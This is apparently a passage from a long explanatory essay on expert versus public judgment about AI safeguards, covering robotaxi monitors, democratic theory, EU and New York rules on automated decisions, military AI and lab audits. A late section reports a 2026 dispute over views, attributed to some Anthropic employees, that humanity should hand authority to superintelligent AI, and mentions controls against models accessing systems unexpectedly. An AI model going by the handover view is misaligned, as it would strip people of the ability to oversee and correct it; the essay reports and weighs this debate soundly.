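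Reassurance can also make people take less care. Bennett (2012) suggests that when people get clean water, they cut back on sanitation, which they may then regard as less necessary. This would explain why some studies find that clean water improves health while others find no benefit or even harm. Someone riding with a monitor might similarly leave their seatbelt off, and a doctor might read a scan less carefully after an AI has checked it.

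A government that acts on a public fear can also spread it, because the government then appears to share the fear. Kuran and Sunstein call the spread of a fear from person to person an "availability cascade", and add that some people hide their doubts to avoid disapproval. Activists can start such a cascade deliberately, with good or bad results.

Suppose the next town has the same substance in its water, and someone there thinks there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous. They assume that officials would treat dangerous water 90% of the time and harmless water 20% of the time. When they hear that Happyville is treating its water, they should raise their estimate to 66% (0.27 divided by 0.41). In a Happyville of 1,000 households, treatment saves $80 per household, or $80,000 a year. If more than 400 households in the next town become worried in this way and each spend $200 on bottled water,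 the treatment does more harm than good.

Officials could avoid sending this signal by explaining that they treated the water because people were afraid of it, and would have done so whether or not it was dangerous. A resident who believes them learns nothing new about the danger, so their estimate stays at 30%. Similarly, a city that requires monitors because they reassure passengers could give that reason and publish the crash rate of unmonitored cars next to the rule. But people who already distrust officials may think the explanation is a cover story.

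A further problem is that uptake reflects only what users think, while robotaxis also put pedestrians and cyclists at risk. Suppose a new kind of vehicle prevents 3 injuries to its riders per million trips but causes 4 more to pedestrians. Any safeguard that attracts riders without making the vehicle safer would then add one injury per million extra trips, however pleased the riders were. Waymo's data suggest that its robotaxis also reduce injuries to pedestrians, so the two groups' interests may coincide there. For other systems, a regulator has to count harm to bystanders separately. (Some people also think bystanders have a right to a say that doesn't depend on anyone's welfare.)

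### Testing before choosing

Both regulators discussed so far treat the disagreement about risk as fixed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider what a regulator should do when it and developers expect different risks and a trial could provide more information. The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to that harm. In their model, such a tax doesn't produce the best outcome because people's beliefs about the risks differ and the regulator can't observe what developers expect.

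One proposed policy has two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. In the proposal's model, this policy leads to the best outcome for society.

A city could use the same approach for the disagreement between experts and the public. It could allow a limited number of robotaxis, some with monitors and some without, randomly assign them to similar routes, and record crashes, interventions and how many people choose to ride. This would provide estimates of both *u* and *g*, the two numbers that determine the choice between safeguards. Uptake would be easier to measure, since every trip counts towards it. At the rate in the IIHS study, unmonitored cars would have about 13 police-reportable crashes in 10 million miles, so even if monitors prevented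 a quarter of them, the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

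## What does democratic legitimacy require?

A trial of robotaxis with and without monitors could show which arrangement prevents more injuries, but not who has the right to choose between them. Suppose a city's voters want monitors, but requiring an audited crash rate instead would prevent 20 more serious injuries a year, even after accounting for how riders respond. Political philosophers disagree about whether the council may still require monitors because they disagree about what gives any government the right to rule.

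### Judging a government by its results

On one view, the right way to make decisions is whichever way produces the best results. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan draws on this view to defend epistocracy, an unpopular alternative to democracy that gives more power to people who know more. Brennan supports it only if it works better than democracy in practice. For example, people might get extra votes for passing a test of basic political knowledge, or a council of well-informed citizens might be able to veto laws. Many voters know very little about politics, yet their choices bind everyone. Brennan compares them to jurors. A defendant could fairly reject the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens likewise have a right not to have high-stakes decisions imposed on them incompetently or in bad faith.

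If only results count, the council should choose the audit, but it doesn't follow that experts should govern. Someone has to decide who counts as competent, and the people who pass a test of competence may know little about the lives of those who fail it. An agency that never has to answer to voters might start to serve the industry it regulates. Hardly any modern state has tried epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, so there is little evidence that it would do better than democracy.

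The philosopher Holm judges algorithms by a similar standard. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes Holm's argument that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm that makes referral decisions. On this view, a person who wants a human to decide has no grounds for complaint if the algorithm is fair and makes fewer mistakes than a human would.

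Results can also count in favour of majority rule. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, under which large groups can be very accurate even if their members aren't. If 1,001 voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about a 74% chance. With 10,001 voters, the majority's chance is about 98%.

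But if each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right falls to about 26% with 1,001 voters and 2% with 10,001. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which they don't when they pick up their fears from friends or from the same video. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote among themselves and get the same benefit. Finally, the theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer. "Do monitors prevent more injuries than audits?" has one, but "How many injuries is a driver's job worth?" may not.

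### An equal say

Thomas Christiano's defence of democracy doesn't rest only on its results. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality*, his central claim is that ordinary people must be able to see that their society's institutions treat them as equals. People disagree about what a good society looks like, and everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience. If an official settles these disagreements alone, everyone else has reason to suspect that their interests come second. An equal vote is a form of equal treatment that anyone can recognise. A welfare calculation might also give everyone equal weight, but most people couldn't check it.

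On this view, the council has a good claim to require monitors. An agency that cancelled the rule because it thought the voters foolish would be treating their judgement as worth less than its own. (The argument is about institutions people can see, not devices they can see, so it gives no special support to a visible safeguard. A council that votes for an audit treats its citizens as equals too.)

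Christiano also sets limits on what a majority may do. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that liberal rights and democracy both rest on equality, so a majority that takes away other people's rights undermines its own claim to be obeyed. In *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, Ten (2011) lists freedom of conscience, association and private pursuits among these rights. According to the publisher's description of Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality*, a majority's authority also weakens, though it doesn't necessarily vanish, if the same minority always loses or if some people lack a basic minimum to live on. A somewhat less effective safeguard doesn't obviously breach any of these limits, but it might if the same group suffered the extra injuries every time and could never win a vote.

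### Why knowing better is not enough

David Estlund cares about both good decisions and equal standing. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to command. His reply to would-be rulers is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

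Most citizens never consented to their government, so something else has to justify its power. Estlund looks for a justification that people with different outlooks could all accept. If one religion were true, its priests would be experts on how to live, but they still couldn't rightly rule people who doubt it. Unreasonable objections, such as those of someone who thinks their own race should rule the others, don't defeat a justification. But many reasonable people would reject any particular list of experts as their rulers.

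Democratic legitimacy requires more than a fair procedure. Tossing a coin would also be fair, because everyone would have the same influence on the result, namely none. Estlund infers that people value voting partly because they expect it to produce better decisions than chance. A democratic law therefore has authority if the procedure behind it tends to produce better decisions than chance, and better decisions than any other procedure that all reasonable outlooks could accept. A procedure that reasonable people could reject has no right to rule them, even if it is more accurate.

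A law can then bind people even when it is mistaken. If a jury convicts an innocent person after a proper trial, the jailer still shouldn't free them. Estlund's other example is an unjustly high tax that a democracy passed after a full debate. Taxpayers have to pay it, within limits, even if their objections were correct. Estlund thinks that never having agreed to the system doesn't release them if it would have been wrong to refuse consent.

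So if the council passes the monitor rule after hearing the evidence, robotaxi companies must obey it despite the 20 injuries, and the city may fine them if they don't. The same reasoning can bind the rule's supporters. In Minneapolis, a majority of the council wanted monitors, but the mayor's veto was part of the same lawful procedure. A poll has no such authority, however large the majority, because the people who answer it don't have to listen to anyone's objections first.

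Estlund's theory is vulnerable if the public does worse than chance on this kind of question. People tend to overestimate dramatic risks, so a vote on an unfamiliar machine might be less reliable than a coin flip. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, concedes that a democracy made up mostly of selfish and uninformed voters would lack the qualities that give it authority. One defence is that the whole process, including the hearings and the chance to repeal mistakes, should be judged over many decisions. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, a thesis on Estlund's theory, goes further and argues that real democracies do no better than a coin flip. It also argues that reasonable people might accept a system that reduced the power of the ignorant, even if they would reject one that raised the power of experts.

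### Can the public choose the ends and experts the means?

A popular compromise is to let the public decide what it wants and let experts work out how to get it. *The Democratization of Science* calls this the standard account and points out that it assumes science is free of values. Christiano supports a version of it. According to *Values Only Voting* (2017), a critical blog post, he thinks citizens are competent to choose a government's aims but would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to choose the best policies. Christiano might therefore tell the council to ask residents what they want monitors for, not just whether they want them.

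The compromise works when people agree on a specific aim, the options differ only in how well they achieve it, and voters can check the result. Under these conditions, most people let engineers decide how thick a bridge's cables should be. Residents could likewise let a safety agency choose between monitors and audits if their only aim were to have as few serious injuries as possible.

But "fewer injuries" may be too vague to settle anything. Suppose the two safeguards would leave the following numbers of injuries each year.

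| | Monitors | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to passengers | 30 | 15 |
| Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists | 10 | 20 |
| Total if every injury counts equally | 40 | 35 |
| Total if an injury to a pedestrian or cyclist counts double | 50 | 55 |

The audit is better if all injuries count equally, but monitors are better if an injury to someone outside the car counts more than 1.5 times as much as an injury to a passenger. One possible reason to weight them differently is that passengers chose the ride and benefit from it. Experts can't determine the right weight from crash statistics. Officials could ask the public, but few people will have thought about the question before seeing what each safeguard does, and they need to see that before they can settle on a weight.

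Safeguards also determine who takes the blame. After the 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber, which owned the car. A city that requires monitors exposes a low-paid worker to that risk on every trip, unless it also changes the law on liability. Two safeguards could lead to the same people being injured but different people being blamed.

The factual question of whether a car is safe can involve a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose an agency must decide whether to allow robotaxis to drive in snow. Wrongly approving them would lead to 30 extra injuries, while wrongly banning them would lead to 10, because people would drive themselves. To minimise expected injuries, the agency should approve the cars only if the chance that they are safe is above 75%. If it thinks an injury caused by a machine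 is twice as bad as one caused by a human driver, the threshold rises to about 86%. An expert who reports only that the cars are "safe" has chosen a threshold, perhaps without noticing.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk makes a similar point about science in general. According to Stern's (2022) review, Pamuk's book *Politics and Expertise* argues that scientific work involves deep uncertainties, which scientists can resolve only by making value judgements. Pamuk (2022) applies the argument to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments relied heavily on scientific advisers, in *Politics and expertise*, a short article based on the book. One of Pamuk's remedies is to let advisory committees publish minority opinions alongside their agreed recommendation, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). In the snow example, a dissenting expert could agree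 with the committee about the evidence but say that it had set the bar too low, and elected officials would then know that they had a choice to make.

Still, not every belief about a safeguard is a value. In *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, Christiansen and Hallsson (2017) largely reject Kahan's proposal that democracies treat people's beliefs about risk much as they treat people's values. They also see problems with Sunstein's preference for leaving risk policy to experts who do cost-benefit analysis.

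### Whose preference counts?

The people a system affects most may be a small part of the public. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that decides welfare claims faster than public servants but usually makes more mistakes (*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*).

The first of their three studies used a representative sample of 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom were claiming welfare. Participants considered 36 versions of the AI. Each version cut an eight-week wait by one to six weeks and wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims than public servants did. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

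On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections in return for a decision one week sooner. But claimants scored 5.9 points lower than other people on willingness to accept the AI's mistakes for the sake of speed. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' scores by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' scores by 4.8 points.

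The British study had 1,462 participants, almost half of whom received Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit. Although the researchers paid for accurate guesses this time, non-claimants still overestimated claimants' scores by 4.2 points. Claimants were off by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits before, or who knew someone on welfare, did not do detectably better. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a human also made no significant difference, whereas the job seekers had strongly preferred having an appeal.

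Because claimants might dislike AI whatever its speed or accuracy, the third study asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI systems, with no human option. Claimants would accept a loss of about 0.2 percentage points in accuracy for each percentage point cut from the waiting time, while non-claimants guessed that claimants would accept 0.4. However, non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy, and Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something else that other people overlook.

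These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, but a general poll would hide them. If a fifth of the population claims welfare, an average gap of 5.9 points puts the overall result only 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that followed the poll would therefore be closer to the wishes of people who don't claim welfare. Here the general public was more willing than the people at risk to accept the less accurate system, although the public is usually pictured as cautious and resistant to efficient machines. Taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in what the system costs, so it doesn't follow that claimants alone should decide.

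Many political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For robotaxis, this group would include pedestrians, cyclists, rideshare drivers, and commuters who can't vote in the city where they work. If an American lab weakens a safeguard on a chatbot used in Kenya, the group would include Kenyans, who can't vote in the United States and whose own government may have little power over the lab. Taken literally, the principle would require a worldwide vote on almost every popular AI product. Under a narrower principle, only people who have to obey the decision get a say, which excludes the Kenyans. Under either principle, a regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give someone who faces a small risk compared with someone who may lose their income.

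### Regulators and private labs

A regulator has authority because elected representatives gave it a job and can take that job away. It has to act within the law, give reasons, and obey the courts, as the American rail regulator found when an appeals court threw out its 2019 decision on train crews. If the law requires an agency to minimise injuries, the agency can choose an audit that most voters dislike without acting undemocratically. But it has to enforce a law that requires a human in the driver's seat, even if its own experts think an audit would work better.

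A private lab has no democratic mandate. Some labs write a list of principles, or "constitution", and train their models to follow it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that when a company like Anthropic does this alone, it asks everyone else to trust it with political choices that it makes on the public's behalf. A lab can't gain a mandate just by running a survey, because it would still choose the questions, the participants, and whether to act on the answers.

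A lab that trains a model on ratings from thousands of people is not holding a vote. Steingrüber and Baum point out that such training is a way to put values into a system, and that someone still has to choose the values. A lab can use the same technique to carry out the wishes of the public, a panel of philosophers or its own managers.

Companies usually don't need a public mandate to design their products. A carmaker can fit better brakes than the law requires without asking anyone. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising case for public control of AI is that the values built into a system may coerce people. This argument succeeds only if AI can coerce its users, doing so without their say would be illegitimate, and a democratic procedure would make it legitimate but expert rule could not. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's rules can often switch to another chatbot, while a welfare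 claimant can't switch to another office. Users would have less choice if one lab dominated the market.

If the public prefers human review to a more effective automated check, a lab can treat that preference as information but doesn't have to follow it. The lab may use the automated check if the law allows it. But if a weaker check would cause extra harm to people who aren't customers, the lab can't defend using it by saying that customers wanted it.

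### The dispute over democratising AI

Some writers think existing laws and regulators give the public too little control over AI. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term: wider access to AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of the profits, and public influence over how society governs it. These can conflict, since a public with influence over governance might vote to restrict access to a dangerous model.

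Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that the call rests on weak grounds, because many uses of AI don't need the special justification that state power does, and that extra participation is redundant where legislatures, regulators and courts already do the job. Participation also takes time and money, which can itself be unfair because some people have less time to spare. It can be morally short-sighted, because participants may overlook people who aren't involved, and it may not remedy the injustices that prompted the call. Himmelreich would rather make the public agencies that carry out laws more democratic.

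These objections count against holding a public meeting on every robotaxi update, but they are weaker where existing institutions haven't acted, as in Minnesota, where the legislature couldn't agree on any rules for driverless cars. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?*, a reply to Himmelreich, argues that communities have local knowledge that can make AI more effective and less harmful, but accepts that organisers must carefully define who takes part and what they decide. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight plausible-sounding objections to democratising AI rest on misconceptions, though they allow that it may have real drawbacks.

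Wielinga and Buijsman argue that participation matters even if it doesn't improve results, because people want a chance to speak and want decision-makers to take their needs seriously. They describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make it seem fairer, but letting the group discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of groups left it as it was. People may have valued the control, or they may have learned by trying other divisions that none was better. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a fair procedure may sometimes have to take priority over the best outcome. But giving people a chance to speak doesn't require giving them the power to decide, so a council could hear every supporter of monitors and still choose the audit.

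In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask which decisions about an AI system the public could help make. These include whether to build the system at all, what data to train it on, how people label that data, how to design the system and what goals to train it to pursue. The public might have no opinion on the type of software used in a hiring system, but strong opinions on how to weigh wrongful rejections against cost. The researchers treat each of these decisions as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

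The theory is useful here because "what the majority wants" may have no clear meaning. Suppose a city has three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rideshare drivers and their supporters | No robotaxis | Monitors | Audit |
| People who think monitors give false comfort | Audit | No robotaxis | Monitors |
| Nervous passengers | Monitors | Audit | No robotaxis |

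Two of the three groups prefer monitors to an audit, two prefer an audit to no robotaxis, and two prefer no robotaxis to monitors. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. If the council first votes between monitors and an audit, and then between the winner and no robotaxis, the city ends up with no robotaxis. If it starts with an audit against no robotaxis, the city ends up with monitors, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

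Social choice theory can help identify such problems and compare voting rules, but it doesn't determine whose preferences to include. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder and think some groups may deserve more weight at some stages. They want the public to set these weights democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, so that companies or technicians can't rig them. But someone has to choose the council, which can reopen the dispute about whom to include. In practice, an existing legislature would probably have to settle it, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends.

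### Accepting a risk and imposing one

Suppose all 20 extra injuries under the monitor rule happened to passengers who knew the figures and chose to ride. Many people would consider the risk largely the passengers' own business, as they would if someone went climbing. If the injuries happened to cyclists instead, the majority would be endangering other people to get something it wanted for itself.

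Most theories of democracy recognise some limit of this kind, for different reasons. Someone who judges by results counts cyclists' injuries the same as anyone else's. Christiano would worry that cyclists are a permanent minority whose interests visibly come second. Estlund would ask whether cyclists could reasonably accept a procedure that let others do this to them. But none of these views gives each cyclist a veto. Every traffic law exposes someone to a risk they didn't choose, and a city that needed everyone's consent couldn't allow cars.

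A risk is easier to justify to the people who bear it if it is small, if they also benefit, and if they impose similar risks on others. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but a cyclist poses almost no danger to a robotaxi's passengers. Compensation helps too, although money can't fully make up for a serious injury. The council would therefore have a stronger case for monitors if it could show that most of the extra injuries would be to willing passengers, or if it spent enough on protected cycle lanes that cyclists were no worse off than under the audit.

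## How do laws and AI companies settle the conflict now?

If an automated system rejects a job applicant in Berlin, European data protection law may entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the decision. An applicant in New York can look up whether the software tends to favour one sex or race, but may have no right to reach a person. From December 2027, another rule will require a human to oversee the software in Berlin, whether or not any applicant complains.

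### Three laws on automated decisions

The Berlin applicant's right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Wang and colleagues call it a qualified right, because a company may still automate a decision if it needs to for a contract, if the law allows it, or if the person explicitly agrees. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

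The right to contest a decision applies only if the decision was "solely" automated. If a recruiter glances at the software's score before rejecting someone, the applicant may lose that right, so an employer has a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. European regulators don't accept a token reviewer, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But applicants can rarely find out how carefully anyone looked at their case.

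Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including some that employers, schools and the police use. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

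Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, people did well when they found out which answers were right, which is information a warning doesn't contain. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point to an uneven division of duties between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. The supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital or employer decides how much time a reviewer gets for each case.

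For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person independently catches 30% of false matches, together they catch 51%. The second person adds little if both are misled by the same resemblance in a blurred photograph. The EU or a member state can waive this check for police and border guards where it considers the check disproportionate, although a false match can do the most harm in their work.

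None of this applies yet, so there is no record of how well Article 14 works. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

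New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, relies on measurement. An employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 40% of men and 24% of women, women's "impact ratio" is 24 divided by 40, or 0.6.

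The law sets no minimum ratio, though a low one may help someone sue under other laws. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that chose applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1.0 while turning away many of the best people.

The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the city's rules don't require the employer to provide one. Employers can also avoid the law altogether by concluding that their recruiters' involvement puts a tool outside it, since the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits for only 18. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't apply to them.

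| | Can the person invoke it? | Does it put a human in the process? | Does it measure outcomes? | Must anyone prove that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | Only when someone asks | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, though another article gives some people a right to an explanation | Yes | No, though other articles require testing and suitable accuracy | Oversight must be "effective", but the article sets no test |
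| Local Law 144 | No, only a right to be told | No | Yes, selection rates by sex and race | No, the employer must publish the ratio but needn't reach any level |

The job seekers in the hiring experiment would probably have liked the New York approach least, since an appeal influenced their choices more than twice as much as a bias audit did. Wang and colleagues conclude that audits and appeals aren't interchangeable. An employer that replaces an appeal with an audit takes away a way for applicants to contest a rejection, and a reviewer who merely signs off on the software's decisions doesn't give them one either.

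### Why an appeal can also reduce errors

A right to contest a decision can direct human attention to the cases that need it. The reviewer in the break-even example corrects 30% of a system's mistakes and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct decisions. Suppose the system rejects 1,000 people, 20 of them by mistake. If the reviewer checks every rejection, they correct 6 mistakes and introduce about 10 new ones.

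Suppose the reviewer sees only appeals, and that half of the 20 wrongly rejected people appeal, along with a tenth of the other 980. The reviewer then gets 108 cases, of which 10 are mistakes. That is about 9%, well above the 3.2% at which this reviewer starts to help. They correct 3 mistakes and add 1, with about a ninth of the work of reviewing all 1,000 people, and could use the time saved to look more closely at each case.

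The benefit disappears if wrongly rejected people are no more likely to appeal than anyone else. That may well be true in hiring, where applicants don't see who else applied. A welfare claimant who knows their own income is better placed to spot a mistake. Appeals also can't correct errors in a person's favour, since someone hired for a job they weren't qualified for has no reason to appeal.

### Human control of weapons

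Governments make similar promises about weapons, with less legal backing. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varies in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

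The broadest wording would require a person to take part in every decision to fire, while the narrowest would let a general order an operation and leave AI to choose all the targets.

Voice of America reported that Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

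A decision to launch nuclear weapons might allow minutes, but some other military decisions allow only seconds. Suppose a missile flying at one kilometre a second appears on a ship's radar 40 kilometres away. If the radar needs 10 seconds to identify it, and the ship has to fire at least 15 seconds before impact, an officer has 15 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together and the officer has to approve each shot, that leaves 1.5 seconds for each.

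An officer in that position can press a button but can hardly exercise judgement. The crew of the Vincennes wrongly overruled their computer under pressure. In 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery in the Gulf made the opposite mistake, trusting their system when it misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. They had very little time to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

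Human judgement can do more good if it comes before the moment of firing. Commanders can decide where a defensive system may fire, for how long and at what kinds of target, and can keep it switched off near civilian air routes. A 2023 Pentagon directive allows this because it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't require a person to approve each shot. But people who hear that "a human decides" may not have this arrangement in mind.

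An informal promise is also hard to check, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval looks much like one that doesn't from the outside. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

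### Audits that both sides want

Experts and the public come closest to agreeing on independent testing of the most advanced AI systems. Most Americans support independent safety standards, and most experts in a survey by Uuk and colleagues expected audits before release to be effective.

In December 2026, the American companies SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted deadlines for something of this kind. They had signed a White House accord in September that set none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists their new commitments.

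| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that monitors model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent board committee (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

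The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Only an outsider with access to the company's systems could check this, so an auditor suits the problem better than a visible human would.

However, the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Auditors also have some reason to go easy on a company that chooses and pays them, a familiar problem in financial auditing. New York's law at least specifies what the auditor must calculate and requires the employer to publish the results.

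The government's own review of advanced models may prevent harm, but it has a related weakness in that outsiders have no reason to accept its verdict beyond trust in the reviewers. In September, a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the review's framework, which the administration has kept confidential (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model fails could help people misuse it. But officials could publish the standard a model has to meet, and whether the model met it, without publishing the tests.

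### Would slowing down make AI safer?

Democrats and Republicans agree less about the speed of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats said AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Among all US adults, 64% said it is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). A CBS News poll in September found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it, according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

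Some people want AI development to slow down for reasons other than safety. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he mainly worried about losing work like his to self-driving trucks, a concern that better safety tests wouldn't address.

Specialists disagree about whether a slowdown would reduce risk. Some AI company leaders want one so that regulation can catch up. Trump has resisted the idea because he fears China would gain an advantage, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

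Much of this disagreement is about who else would slow down. Suppose a careful lab is four months ahead of a careless one. If both pause for six months, both have time to look for faults, but if only the careful lab pauses, the careless one overtakes it. Even a pause that everyone observes helps only if the labs use it to make their systems safer, and it delays benefits such as new medicines. No experiment has measured the net effect, so the public's preference conflicts with some experts' views and agrees with others', but it doesn't contradict any established finding.

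### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should ever give to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters better than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, which people ought to use once statistics show they are safer.

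Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". But Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic replied that he has often called for human control and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Two executives at other companies had already taken the opposite side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wants people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

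Amodei answered that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more automation would often save lives. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), adds that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free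 will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

The three men say almost the same thing about governing. Any real differences are about which tasks to hand over and when, and slogans don't show those.

Amodei's distinction is useful because the comparison with cars works only where people agree on what counts as success. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. No similar measure exists for how to distribute wealth. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI systems doing this in one possible future economy. A more capable system could predict the effects of each policy, but people would still disagree about which effects they wanted.

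The distinction between giving AI a task and letting it govern is less clear when a state automates many tasks. A state could automate decisions on tax returns, welfare claims and bail applications without ever voting to let AI govern. It could then find that nobody left on the staff could do the work, as in the tax office in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand what is happening.

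### Asking the user first

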